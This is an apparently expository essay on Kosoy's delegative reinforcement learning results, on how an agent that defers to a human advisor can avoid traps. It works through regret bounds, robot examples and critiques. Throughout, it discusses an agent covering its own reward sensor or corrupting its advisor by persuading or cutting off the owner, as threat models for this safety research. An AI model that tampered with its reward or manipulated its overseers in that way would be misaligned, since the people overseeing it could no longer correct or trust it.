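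A commenter on *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that the exponent 1/3 comes from balancing two losses. Suppose the threshold is 1/(β·tᵃ), with the exponent a to be chosen.

When the agent acts alone, it loses less than 1/(β·tᵃ) a round. About t rounds matter, so the total is at most about t^(1−a)/β.

When the agent delegates, the advisor's mistakes cause some loss. An action with loss ℓ contributes at most ℓ·e^(−βℓ) to the expected loss. This bound is small when ℓ is small, and also when ℓ is large, because the advisor rarely makes large mistakes. Its maximum is 1/(eβ), so the expected loss from a delegated round is on the order of 1/β.

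The number of delegated rounds depends on how much the agent learns from each one. Near the threshold, the hypotheses may differ by only about t^(−a) in how likely the advisor is to take some action. Detecting a bias of size b in a coin takes on the order of 1/b² tosses, and by the same reasoning the agent needs about t^(2a) delegations. In Kosoy's information-based proof, the agent starts with a fixed amount of uncertainty, and each delegation removes, on average, at least an amount proportional to t^(−2a). The total loss from delegating is therefore about t^(2a)/β.

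The following figures are for a horizon of a million rounds, leaving out constant factors.

| Exponent a | Loss from acting alone | Loss from delegating |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 31,600/β | 1,000/β |
| 1/3 | 10,000/β | 10,000/β |
| 1/2 | 1,000/β | 1,000,000/β |

The two losses are equal when 1 − a = 2a, which gives a = 1/3. Each loss is then about t^(2/3)/β, which shrinks to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

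Over a horizon of t steps, the agent delegates to the advisor about t^(2/3) times. That is about 10,000 times, or 1 per cent of the steps, when t is a million, and about a million times, or 0.1 per cent, when t is a billion. An agent with a longer horizon delegates more often in total, but on a smaller share of its steps.

The proof also requires the agent to discard any hypothesis whose probability drops below t^(−1/3), which is 1 per cent when the horizon t is a million. The agent may accidentally discard the true hypothesis, but with N hypotheses that start out equally likely, this risk adds at most (N − 1)/t^(1/3) to the average regret.

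Kosoy then extends the result from a finite list of hypotheses to an infinite one. She also shows that an agent that maximises expected value under its prior does as well in the limit, as long as the prior gives every hypothesis on the list nonzero probability. The choice among such priors affects how fast the agent learns, but not the limit.

### Trap, idle, work

Kosoy illustrates the rule with an environment with three actions. One springs a trap, after which the reward is 0 forever. Another does nothing and earns 0 for the round. The third earns 1. For the cleaning robot, these could be jumping down the cellar stairs, standing still, and cleaning. The agent doesn't know which action is which, so it has six hypotheses, one for each way of assigning the three roles.

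With a horizon of t = 1,000,000, an advisor right at the boundary has β = t^(2/3) = 10,000. Idling loses one millionth of the value, so she can idle e^(−0.01) times as often as she works, or about 99 idle rounds for every 100 working ones. That would make her a poor cleaner, but jumping down the stairs loses all of the value, so she does it with probability at most e^(−10,000).

This advisor earns about half of the possible value, and the agent would earn the same if it delegated every round. Instead, it delegates for a while, notes which action she takes most often, and repeats that action from then on. The table shows roughly what the agent earns if the advisor's mistakes are as frequent as the definition allows.

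| Advisor | Horizon | Advisor alone | Rounds delegated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = t^(2/3) | 1 million | 0.50 | 160,000 | 0.91 |
| β = t^(2/3) | 1 billion | 0.50 | 36 million | 0.98 |
| β = t | 1 million | 0.73 | 100 | above 0.999 |

In the first row, the agent has to detect that the advisor works in 50.25 per cent of rounds and idles in 49.75 per cent. After 10,000 delegations, the action it has seen most often is the right one with a probability of only about 69 per cent. Raising that probability to 98 per cent takes 160,000 delegations. The constant factors that the t^(2/3) rule leaves out therefore matter a lot. They are larger in the general proof, whose bound for three actions and six hypotheses is about 323 × t^(2/3) delegations. For a horizon of a million rounds, the bound is about 3.2 million delegations, which is more than the total number of rounds. The theorem describes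 what happens as the horizon grows without limit, so a designer with a particular horizon in mind can't get a useful number from it.

### Can an advisor who might slip keep the agent safe?

An advisor who takes every action with some probability will occasionally jump down the stairs. Tom Everitt, first author of the work on corrupted reward channels, questioned Kosoy about this in the comments.

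He asked how such an advisor could protect the agent at all. Kosoy replied that the probability of a fatal slip goes to zero as the horizon grows, because β grows too. He then asked why the agent wouldn't delegate forever, if there is always some chance that the advisor will save it from an infinite loss. Values in this model lie between 0 and 1, so the agent loses at most 1 in a trap and can accept a small enough chance of falling into one. By delegating constantly, it loses half the value in the three-action example. Designers could also penalize the agent for each question, and Kosoy says the proof would need only a simple adjustment.

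Everitt then gave an argument for his doubt. The agent relies on the advisor to avoid traps, but the advisor takes any action of finite cost with some positive probability, and traps have a finite cost. So the agent falls into a trap with positive probability. An agent with a fixed chance of being trapped loses at least a fixed share of the reward, however long it runs, so its total regret grows in proportion to time.

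The argument is correct for a single, unchanging policy. Kosoy answered that the agent and the advisor each have a different policy for each horizon, and that p shrinks as the horizon grows. The regret on the 0-to-1 scale can then go to zero even though p is positive at every horizon.

This settles the logical question, but the theorem makes a strong assumption about the advisor. Suppose the advisor has a one-in-10,000 chance of a fatal slip in each delegated round, whatever the horizon. Over 10,000 delegations, the chance of at least one fatal slip is about 63 per cent, and a longer horizon increases it. An advisor whose care doesn't increase with the stakes fails the assumption, even if she is very careful by ordinary standards.

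### Corruption as an event the advisor dreads

So far the advisor has always been reliable. To model corruption, Kosoy chooses an event that stays true once it has happened, such as "someone has cut the cable" or "the robot has persuaded the owner to change their mind". After that, the advisor may do anything.

The event has to be *avoidable*, meaning that some policy gets close to the best possible value and, with a probability approaching 1, prevents the event for much longer than the horizon. This condition would not hold if the robot could do its job only by deceiving the owner, or if the cable were sure to fail within a week.

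The remaining condition is that, before she is corrupted, the advisor must be β-rational for an imaginary version of the world in which the agent follows the worst possible policy forever once she is corrupt. She then assigns a very large loss to any action that leads to corruption, so she takes it with exponentially small probability. Kosoy considers this condition much too strong, because by the time the advisor becomes corrupt, the agent may already know enough to notice and carry on without her, and even an agent with nothing but its prior would usually do better than the worst policy.

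Worlds A and B show how this keeps the robot from covering the sensor. The two worlds are equally probable, the horizon is a million rounds, and β = t. The robot can clean or cover the sensor, and covering it is permanent.

In world A, covering the sensor loses 0.6, so the owner essentially never does it. In world B, cleaning for one more round loses only 0.4/t, because she can still cover the sensor in the next round. She may therefore delay, but she covers it in at least 60 per cent of the rounds where she has the choice. Neither action is below the robot's threshold at the start, so the robot delegates.

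Suppose the owner cleans. In world B, the probability of this was at most 40 per cent, so the odds of world B fall by a factor of at least 2.5. After she has cleaned five times, world B has a probability of about 1 per cent. The expected loss from cleaning is below the threshold, so the robot cleans by itself from then on.

In world A, the robot's regret is negligible. In world B, the owner would have to clean five times in a row to mislead the robot, which has a probability of about 1 per cent. Its regret would then be 0.4, so the expected regret is about 0.004. Without an advisor, the lowest regret the robot could achieve was 0.24.

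The robot reached this result without ever choosing to cover the sensor. It only needed to see that someone who knew the house, and could have covered the sensor, kept choosing not to. A reading from the covered state would have been 1 in both worlds, so it wouldn't have helped the robot tell them apart.

The no-free-lunch theorem still holds, but it no longer applies to this set of worlds. Its proof needs pairs of worlds that look identical to the agent, and the agent can now distinguish these worlds by the advisor's behaviour. Kosoy's result would fail if the robot also had to consider a world C, in which covering the sensor is good but the owner never does it. Kosoy's conditions exclude world C by assumption.

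### What "avoidable" leaves out

One commenter objected that temporary harms trivially satisfy the avoidability condition. The commenter argued that the event "someone hits the agent in the face with a brick before round 3" counts as avoidable even if the agent's policies always lead to it, because a single bad round hardly affects long-run value.

Under the posted definition, a policy must avoid the event for a period that grows faster than the horizon. The objection as stated fails because it assumes that a short period, even a single round, is enough. A brick counts as avoidable if the agent could dodge it, but not if it always hits the agent.

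However, the theorem bounds the value the agent loses but doesn't directly limit how often it corrupts its advisor. If the robot deceives the owner for one afternoon and the floors stay almost as clean, its regret barely changes. The same is true if it has already learned what she wants and keeps cleaning properly after cutting her off. Anyone who objects to manipulation itself, and not only to its effect on the outcome, would have to make the true reward penalize it.

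It also matters that the advisor and the agent can take the same actions. *CIRL Wireheading* (tom4everitt, 2017) gives the example of an agent that misreads a person's actions in a corrupt state and stays there. A commenter pointed out that the agent could reach that state but the person couldn't, so her behaviour elsewhere gave no evidence about it. Similarly, if the robot has a tool arm that can reach a cable its owner can't, it learns nothing from the fact that she doesn't cut the cable. In Kosoy's model, the advisor can take any action the agent can, so the agent can learn something about a state from the advisor avoiding it.

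Everitt replied that the difference in abilities isn't essential. The move to the corrupt state could happen at random, as long as the agent can then choose to stay there and the person's earlier actions are uninformative. Kosoy's theorem doesn't cover that case either, unless the chance of the random move approaches zero as the horizon grows, because otherwise no policy can prevent the move.

### Infinite reluctance and partial corruption

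In November 2017, Kosoy replaced the worst-policy condition with a more general one in *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*. The new definition starts from what the advisor does. It assigns each action a number L, which measures her reluctance to take it:

probability of a = e^(−β·L(a)) × probability of the advisor's likeliest action.

Her favourite action has L = 0, and an action she would never take has L = ∞. In the simplest case, the definition requires that along every possible course of events

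L₀ + γL₁ + γ²L₂ + … ≥ ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …

where Lₙ is her reluctance about the action in round n and ℓₙ is the value that action really loses. Her total reluctance has to be at least as large as the total damage. The full definition asks for this only on average, and allows a shortfall that vanishes as the horizon grows.

Because the condition concerns totals, the advisor can be badly wrong in some rounds if she is reluctant enough in others. Suppose the only way to corrupt her is through an action she never takes. The left-hand side is then infinite for any course of events that includes corruption, so the inequality holds whatever she does afterwards. She no longer has to imagine the worst possible policy, as long as she refuses that one action.

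The same accounting covers partial corruption. Suppose the corrupted advisor underestimates the damage of each action by up to δ. About t later rounds matter, so her total error can be as large as δ·t. The definition still holds if her reluctance on the way into the corrupt state exceeds the real loss by at least that much.

With a horizon of 1,000 rounds, wasting one round loses 0.001. The following table takes β = 100 and assumes that a single step leads to corruption and does no harm in itself.

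| What the corrupted advisor overlooks | δ | Extra reluctance needed | How often she may take the corrupting step, compared with her favourite action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full round's reward, every round | 0.001 | 1 | e^(−100) |
| Half a round's reward | 0.0005 | 0.5 | e^(−50) |
| A hundredth of a round's reward | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 37% |

So an advisor can be fairly relaxed about a step that would make her judgement only slightly worse. If corruption takes several steps, she can spread her reluctance over them. An owner whom the robot could wear down completely in ten nudges would need an extra reluctance of about 0.1 at each one, so she would take each nudge at most e^(−10) times (about 1/22,000) as often as her favourite action.

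The agent follows the same rule but averages L instead of the real loss. In Kosoy's proof, this restricts which actions the agent can take on its own. It keeps only hypotheses with a probability above t^(−1/3), and it acts alone only if the average reluctance is below 1/(β·t^(1/3)). The reluctance must then be below 1/β in every hypothesis it has kept, since a higher value in even one would push the average over the threshold. A reluctance below 1/β means that the advisor would take the action at least e^(−1) (about 37 per cent) as often as her favourite one.

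So this agent never takes an action on its own unless the advisor would also take it fairly often under every hypothesis the agent has not ruled out. An action that corrupts the advisor under even one of those hypotheses has infinite average reluctance. The agent may take it only after ruling out that hypothesis, as it would if it saw the advisor take the action herself. The agent could still corrupt the advisor if it ruled out the true hypothesis by mistake or never considered it.

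In the revised theorem, β must still grow faster than t^(2/3) and the regret still goes to zero, but the bound gains a term for the vanishing shortfall. The main improvement over the old definition is that the advisor's caution before corruption only has to match the damage her corrupted judgement could do. If corruption would leave her useless, she must still be reliably unwilling to take the first step.

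### An advisor who has only beliefs

The advisor in these results acts as if she knows the true environment, including its hidden traps. Kosoy calls this unrealistic, but the agent has to learn about the traps from somewhere. An AI designer can still reasonably hope that the system will do as well as the designer's knowledge permits. Writing that knowledge into a prior by hand would be hard, but an advisor can convey it through her choices.

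A corollary in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes this precise. The advisor now assigns probabilities to the possible environments, and her choices are β-rational given those probabilities. The agent must consider her *calibrated*, meaning that if it learned that she gives the cellar stairs a probability of 10 per cent, it would do the same. The agent's expected value, averaged over the advisor's beliefs, then approaches the highest that any policy could achieve.

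Suppose the robot earns 0.6 a round on its side of a closed door. The owner thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the door leads to a filthy room, where the robot would earn 0.9, and a 10 per cent chance that it leads to the stairs, where it would earn nothing. She therefore values opening the door at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the robot will learn to open it. If she is right about the odds, one robot in ten will fall down the stairs. Under the corollary, this still counts as a success, because she would have made the same gamble.

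If the true chance of stairs is 50 per cent, the robot still opens the door, even though doing so is worth only 0.45 and it should have stayed where it was. The guarantee makes the agent as good as the advisor's beliefs, and nothing in the model corrects those beliefs where a mistake would be fatal.

A second corollary gives a stronger result when the advisor's uncertainty is harmless, meaning that some policy can learn to do well in every environment the advisor considers possible. The agent then approaches the best value for the environment it is actually in. For example, suppose the owner is unsure only about which room gets dirty fastest. The robot can find out by looking, and it can recover from any wrong guess.

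Kosoy soon tried to weaken the demands on the advisor. In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, she describes her method as making as many simplifying assumptions as possible without losing the problem's core difficulty, finding a solution, and then relaxing the assumptions. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, from October 2017, drops the requirement that the advisor's most likely action be the optimal one, which she called "rather strong", but in exchange requires that the agent be able to observe a reward.

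## What can be guaranteed with an advisor who is safe but not skilled?

*Delegative reinforcement learning*, Kosoy's setting for an agent that can see its reward, is meant for advisors who avoid disasters and occasionally do the best thing. For example, many people could keep a robot away from the cellar stairs without being very good at cleaning a house. Kosoy (2019) works out the bounds in detail in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New paper* (2019) that she would present the work at a safety workshop of the ICLR machine-learning conference.

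### Two environments that look the same

The 2019 paper opens with an example in which no agent can succeed unaided. The agent starts in a state s₁, where the reward is 1 per round, and has two actions, a and b. In the first environment, action a keeps it in s₁, and action b moves it to a state s₂, where the reward is 0 forever. In the second environment, the effects of a and b are swapped.

The agent must take one of the two actions in the first round, and nothing it has seen helps it choose. Suppose it picks b with probability p. The wrong choice forfeits every reward after the first, which is a share γ of the total value. The agent's regret is therefore at least γp in the first environment and at least γ(1 − p) in the second. These two bounds add up to γ, so the regret is at least γ/2 in one of the environments. This lower bound is 0.495 with a horizon of 100 rounds and approaches 0.5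 as the horizon grows.

The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt rewards relied on a reward that might be false. Here the reward is always accurate but arrives too late. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

Most learning theory avoids the problem either by assuming that there are no traps or by dividing time into episodes. Episodic results either return the agent to the start after each episode or compare its performance only with the best possible from the state in which that episode began. An agent that fell down the stairs in episode 3 can get a perfect score for episode 4 by the second standard, since no agent could have done better from the bottom of the stairs. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for this standard eventually enter every trap they come across, because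 they never stop exploring.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a stronger result of this kind. They consider agents that eventually act optimally, from wherever they have ended up, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They also assume that the true environment offers no way to get almost the maximum reward forever. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, so with probability 1, any given event either happens or moves permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or too restricted to destroy itself.

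An advisor makes Kosoy's example easy to solve. In the first environment, action b destroys all future value, so a sane advisor never takes it, and in the second she never takes action a. The agent delegates once, sees which action she takes, and repeats that action forever with no regret.

### What a sane advisor has to do

Let V⁰(s) be the best value anyone could get from state s, and Q⁰(s, a) the best value anyone could get after taking action a there, both in the limit as the horizon grows without end. An advisor is *ε-sane* if, in every state s,

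1. she takes only actions with Q⁰(s, a) = V⁰(s), and
2. she takes some optimal action with a probability above ε.

"Optimal" here means best for every sufficiently long horizon.

The first condition rules out traps but allows laziness, because the loss from standing still for one round shrinks to zero as the horizon grows. So an advisor who stands still in nine rounds out of ten and cleans in the tenth is sane for any ε below 0.1, although she herself earns only a tenth of the possible reward.

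A sane advisor may also take a gamble that is worth taking. If what lies behind the closed door is determined at random when someone opens it, she may open it when the chance of stairs is 10 per cent, but never when it is 50 per cent.

The number ε can stay the same however long the horizon is, whereas β in Kosoy's earlier theorem had to grow with it. But the first condition allows no exceptions, so a sane advisor must have zero probability of jumping down the stairs, even though a β-rational advisor could do so with a tiny probability.

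### How the agent decides when to ask

The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses. Each one describes how the environment responds to actions and how the advisor behaves in each state. All of them have the same reward function, and the advisor is ε-sane under each. The agent then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a hypothesis at random, using the probabilities it currently gives them.
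2. For an interval of T rounds, it follows the best policy for that hypothesis.
3. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it still holds. If the advisor would never take that action in the present state under even one of them, the agent delegates instead.
4. After each round, it updates the probabilities from the new state and, if it delegated, from what the advisor did.
5. It drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

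If the agent drops the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that the advisor might take under every remaining hypothesis. If there is no such action, it delegates.

As long as the agent holds the true hypothesis, every action it takes alone is one that the real advisor might take, and she takes only safe actions. So the agent can enter a trap on its own only after dropping the true hypothesis. Each time it drops a hypothesis, the chance that the dropped hypothesis is true is at most η. The agent can drop at most N − 1 hypotheses, since one must remain, so the total risk is at most (N − 1)η. Accepting this risk lets the agent act on its own even when there is a small probability that the action is unsafe.

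The agent can sometimes take an action without having seen the advisor take it in the same state. For example, the robot can mop the bathroom after seeing the advisor mop the kitchen if, under every remaining hypothesis, someone who mops the kitchen might also mop the bathroom.

In the trap, idle and work example, suppose the advisor works in one round out of ten, idles in the others and never springs the trap. The robot doesn't know which action is which. Once the advisor idles, the robot can identify that action from the reward of 0, since a sane advisor would not have sprung the trap. Two hypotheses remain about which of the other actions is work and which is the trap. The best action under either hypothesis would be fatal under the other, so the robot delegates until the advisor works, which takes ten rounds on average. After that, the robot works in every round.

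With a horizon of a million rounds, the robot's regret is about 0.00001, while the advisor's own regret would be 0.9. The agent needed about 160,000 delegations with the β-rational advisor at the boundary of the earlier theorem. It needs far fewer here because it can see the reward and the word "never" in the definition makes a single action conclusive.

### The bounds and what they are made of

Kosoy's theorem bounds the regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, by a constant times

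ηN + τ/T + √((1 − γ)·T·ln N / η) + (1 − γ)·T·(ln N / η²)·(1/ε + |A|).

|A| is the number of ordinary actions. τ measures how costly a mistake can be when it isn't fatal, and is roughly the number of rounds the agent needs to recover from it.

The first term is the risk of dropping the true hypothesis. The second comes from changing plans, since an interval may end with the robot somewhere inconvenient for its next plan. Longer intervals mean fewer changes. The third is the loss from following wrong hypotheses, which is limited because the agent learns from it. If the rewards would look the same whichever hypothesis were true, the policy it is following is good under all of them. Otherwise, the rewards help it tell the hypotheses apart.

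A similar argument limits the last term, the loss from delegating. In the typical case, the agent delegates because the advisor takes some action with a probability above ε under one hypothesis and never takes it under another. The agent drops hypotheses with a probability below η, so both of these have at least that probability. Watching the advisor therefore reduces the agent's uncertainty by an average on the order of ηε. The agent starts with an uncertainty of ln N, so it can expect to delegate only about ln N/(ηε) times.

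The designer chooses η and T. The following table gives the four terms for a horizon of a million rounds, leaving out N, τ, ε, |A| and the constant.

| η | T | Dropping the truth | Changing plans | Wrong hypotheses | Delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.032 | 32 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

The terms balance when η is about (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T is about (1 − γ)^(−1/4). The regret is then of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, these are about 0.03 and 32 for t = 1,000,000. Kosoy's theorem for β-rational advisors has a better regret rate, t^(−1/3), which is 0.01 for the same t, but its agent delegates about 10,000 times.

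The bound on delegations limits the probability of a very large number of them, not the average number. For the same horizon, and ignoring constants, the chance of more than K delegations is at most about 0.03 + 32/K, so the chance of more than 3,200 is at most about 0.04. The 0.03 comes from the possibility that the agent has dropped the true hypothesis, after which the proof doesn't limit how often it delegates.

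The constants can be large. To hold under every single hypothesis and not just on average, the regret bound needs the factor

(N⁶·ln N·(1/ε + |A|)·(τ + 1))^(1/4).

With two hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and no recovery time, the factor is about 4.8, which turns 0.03 into 0.15. With ten hypotheses, the factor is about 72 and the bound rises to 2.3, which is useless because regret can't exceed 1. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 would take a horizon of about 280 billion rounds, even if the unknown constant in front were 1. The three-action example shows that the agent can do far better than the bound, but a designer can't rely on that. The designer also has to fix the horizon beforehand, because η and T depend on it.

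### A list of hypotheses or a measure of similarity

The theorem covers a finite number of states and a finite list of hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent in the real world will probably never see exactly the same state twice, and they prove a result for infinitely many states. Their agent starts with a measure of distance between states instead of a list of hypotheses, and it asks for help when the current state is too unlike those it already knows. If what the agent has learned in one state carries over to similar ones, its average regret and the share of rounds in which it asks for help both go to zero.

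Their regret compares the agent with its mentor rather than with the best possible policy. If the mentor cleans in one round out of ten, a robot that does the same has no regret by this standard, whereas Kosoy's robot has to approach cleaning in every round.

The result for infinitely many states is also weaker when each state takes many numbers to describe. With n numbers per state, the total regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For n = 1 this is T^(3/4), the same rate as Kosoy's. For n = 10, the average regret over a million rounds is still about 0.53, ignoring constant factors.

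Plaut and colleagues also write that Kosoy's bound grows linearly with the number of states. Her theorem states the bound in terms of the number of hypotheses, not states, although a more complicated house may well require more hypotheses. Their other criticism, that updating probabilities over every plausible environment is intractable without strong assumptions, is harder to answer, because Kosoy's finite list of hypotheses is one such assumption.

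An agent that rarely asks for help does need some such restriction. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that, in general, an agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds can do arbitrarily badly, even if its mentor can always avoid catastrophe. To get a positive result, the paper assumes that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's. Kosoy's list of hypotheses, each of which describes the advisor, imposes a similar restriction.

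### Corrupt states as dead ends

So far the agent could trust its reward everywhere, which isn't true of a robot that can cover its own sensor. Kosoy's 2017 version adds corrupt states. Under each hypothesis, some states are corrupt and the others are not, and the hypotheses may disagree about which. The agent starts in an uncorrupt state. The advisor is *locally sane* if the following holds in every uncorrupt state:

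- None of the actions she might take leads to a corrupt state.
- She never destroys long-term value.
- She takes a nearly optimal action with a probability above ε.
- At least one nearly optimal action is certain not to lead to a corrupt state.

In corrupt states, the advisor may do anything. The last condition, which concerns the world more than her, is that the robot can do its job well without corrupting anyone.

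Another condition is that a situation that is uncorrupt under two hypotheses must have the same reward under both. The observed reward is then reliable wherever nothing is corrupt, but the value of a corrupt state can differ by any amount between hypotheses.

Kosoy reduces this problem to the previous one by altering the hypotheses. In each of them, she replaces all the corrupt states with a single state that has a reward of 0 and no way out, which makes corruption another trap. The advisor never enters this trap, so the advisor is sane in the ordinary sense, and the altered hypotheses all have the same reward function again. The earlier theorem therefore applies to them.

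A policy that does well in the altered world also does well in the real one. The agent gets at least as much value in the real world, because no corrupt state there can be worth less than 0. The best achievable value differs between the two worlds only by order 1 − γ, because a nearly optimal policy can avoid corruption altogether. Suppose the best value in the altered world is 0.60 and the agent gets 0.57. With a horizon of a million rounds, the best value in the real world is only about a millionth higher. The agent gets at least 0.57 there, so its regret is at most about 0.03.

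The proof also excludes any state that the agent can't reach from the start. Traps remain because the agent can reach them. The robot, for example, can get from the hall to the bottom of the stairs, even though it can't get back.

With the replacement, the robot plans as if the covered state were worth 0 under any hypothesis in which that state is corrupt, whatever its sensor would read there. The high reading no longer gives the robot a reason to go there. The robot still has to find out which hypothesis is true, and it uses the advisor to do that.

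### Worlds A and B with a sane advisor

The covered state now counts as corrupt in world A, where it is worthless, but not in world B, where the owner wants the sensor covered. The robot again starts by assigning the two worlds equal probability.

In world A, a locally sane advisor never covers the sensor, because that would lead to a corrupt state. In world B, covering it is the best action, so with ε = 0.1 she covers it at least about one time in ten and may clean the rest of the time.

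Suppose the horizon is 100 million rounds, which makes the threshold η about 1 per cent and the interval T about 100 rounds. If the robot picks world A, it plans to clean. The advisor might clean in either world, so the robot cleans without delegating, and it learns nothing because the reward is 0.6 in both. If the robot picks world B, it plans to cover the sensor. The advisor would never do that in world A, so the robot delegates.

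If the advisor covers the sensor even once, the robot can rule out world A. The table is calculated on the assumption that she covers the sensor exactly one time in ten in world B, so the odds of world B fall by a tenth each time she cleans instead.

| Delegations, with the sensor still bare | Probability of world B | Chance of seeing this if B is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
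| 20 | 11% | 12% |
| 30 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| 44 | 0.96% | 0.97% |

After 44 delegations, the probability of world B is below 1 per cent, so the robot discards it and cleans alone from then on. An interval of 100 rounds is long enough for this to happen the first time the robot picks world B.

In world A, the robot has no regret. In world B, there is about a 1 per cent chance that the advisor never covers the sensor in those 44 rounds, in which case the robot loses 0.4 in every round after that. Its expected regret is therefore about 0.004, the same as with the β-rational advisor. With the β-rational advisor, the robot needed only five delegations, because she had to cover the sensor much more often in world B. The general argument in Kosoy's proof gives only an upper bound of about 1,800 delegations on average in this case.

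### When waiting is dangerous

A locally sane advisor never loses long-term value, which is a demanding condition if the house is already in danger. Suppose gas is leaking in the cellar, and each round carries a small chance of an explosion that would destroy the house. Each round of delay then loses some long-term value, so a locally sane advisor would have to be dealing with the leak already, in the best possible way. The guarantee would therefore cover only robots whose owners could handle such dangers without them. Kosoy found this unsatisfactory because she wants guarantees for an AI that can prevent catastrophes its human operator can't, such as the creation of a hostile AI.

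She therefore distinguishes three kinds of state. In *safe* states, someone has already dealt with the catastrophe, and in *dangerous* states, it may still happen. *Corrupt* states are defined as before. A good policy for dealing with the danger never leads to a corrupt state and never goes from a safe state back to a dangerous one. The *mitigation time* m is the average number of rounds such a policy needs to get from a dangerous state to a safe one.

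In dangerous states, the environment and the advisor may now each do something disastrous with probability δ in each round. Apart from those cases, the advisor must never enter a corrupt state or take an action that spoils the long-run prospect of reaching safety, and with probability above ε she must take the action that the best policy would take. In safe states, she must still always be sane.

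If disasters are much more frequent than one per horizon, and the mitigation time is much shorter than the horizon, the agent's regret is at most of order

δ·m^(1/4)·t^(3/4).

This formula multiplies the number of rounds the agent loses to learning by the risk δ in each, as if it spent all of them in danger. In a world without the leak, the agent loses about (m/t)^(1/4) of the value while learning, which amounts to m^(1/4)·t^(3/4) rounds.

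With a horizon of a trillion rounds, a mitigation time of ten rounds and a leak of one in ten billion, the bound is about 0.18, ignoring constants. If nobody dealt with the danger, we would expect about 100 disasters over the same horizon, so the house would almost certainly be lost.

Kosoy thinks it is reasonably realistic to require a sane advisor in safe states. This requirement means roughly that the agent can rearrange the world in a way the advisor would endorse, without destroying much value, so that no catastrophe remains that only the agent could prevent. The agent might even build other machines to do the work and then destroy itself. After that, neither the original agent nor the advisor acting through it can affect anything, so every policy for the agent counts as optimal.

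### Searching for a code

Kosoy's example works like a keypad that shuts off the gas to a house when someone enters a secret code of n binary digits. The keys are 0, 1 and delete. When the display is full, pressing either digit key submits the code. The right code makes the house safe forever, and a wrong one destroys it. Each key press before submission also carries a risk δ of disaster. The reward is 1 in every round until a disaster happens and 0 from then on.

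The advisor can recognise the right code but can't find it. Until the display is full, she presses each of the three keys with equal probability. If the display shows the right code, she submits it with probability ε and otherwise deletes a digit. If it shows a wrong code, she almost always deletes a digit, but submits the code with probability δ.

There are 2ⁿ possible codes, so an advisor working alone would need on the order of 2ⁿ key presses. Kosoy sets δ at about n^(−5) and the horizon at about n⁶. As n grows, the advisor's probability of catastrophe approaches 1, while the agent's risk falls as n^(−1/4). The best policy types the code and submits it, with a risk of about n^(−4).

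| n | Risk under the best policy | Bound on the agent's risk | Disasters to expect in 2ⁿ key presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000006 | 0.47 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 0.000001 | 0.43 | 44 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.32 | 10²⁰ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.10 | more than 10²⁹⁹⁰ |

Again, the figures leave out constant factors.

Each of the agent's hypotheses includes a particular code. The agent picks a hypothesis and types its code, which it can do without asking the advisor because she might press any key herself while entering a code. The agent doesn't submit the code itself, because under the other hypotheses the code is wrong and the advisor would not submit it. Instead, it delegates to the advisor and sees whether she submits the code.

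With few candidates, the actual risk can be far below the bound. Suppose n = 30, ε = 0.1, and the agent tries ten candidate codes one after another. If it drops a candidate once its probability is below 0.1 per cent, it needs at most about 66 refusals for each. Including typing, that comes to about 2,000 rounds, over which the risk of a disaster is only about 0.01 per cent. The larger risk, at most 0.9 per cent, is that the agent drops the right code because the advisor never submitted it.

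In the earlier theorems, the advisor could already do everything that her agent ended up doing, even if she did it rarely. Here, she might still make each key press individually, but she has almost no chance of making the right ones in order before a disaster. This matters for any agent meant to outperform its advisor, because she doesn't have to know how to solve the problem as long as she can recognise a solution and won't be corrupted while she checks it. Kosoy compares the code on the display to a plan that a human overseer may approve or reject, as in Paul Christiano's proposal for *approval-directed* agents, which choose the actions their overseer would rate most highly.

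The agent's advantage over the advisor comes from its prior. The number of hypotheses stays fixed as n grows, so the right code is always on a short list. Kosoy notes that the result extends to infinitely many hypotheses, but the bound then depends on how much probability the prior gives to the true one. If the agent considered all 2ⁿ codes equally likely, it would have to show the advisor about half of them on average before reaching the right one. At n = 30, that is more than 500 million codes, and a disaster is expected every 24 million rounds, so the agent would almost certainly fail too.

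## Can human advisors meet these assumptions?

Kosoy defines the locally sane advisor in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* and calls the requirement "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". While uncorrupt, the advisor must never do anything that might corrupt her. The guarantees also depend on assumptions unrelated to her judgement. One of the agent's hypotheses must be true, and the world must have a finite number of states or be similarly well behaved. The agent must affect the world only through the actions it chooses, and it needs enough computing power to find the best policy for each hypothesis.

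### A slip that looks like permission

Suppose the owner, steering the robot by remote control, occasionally mops the top step of the cellar stairs, with a 1 per cent chance each time that the robot falls. A sane advisor would never take this risk, so when she does it and the robot doesn't fall, the robot drops every hypothesis in which the step is dangerous, including the true one. It may then mop the step by itself every day, and after 100 days the chance that it has fallen is about 63 per cent.

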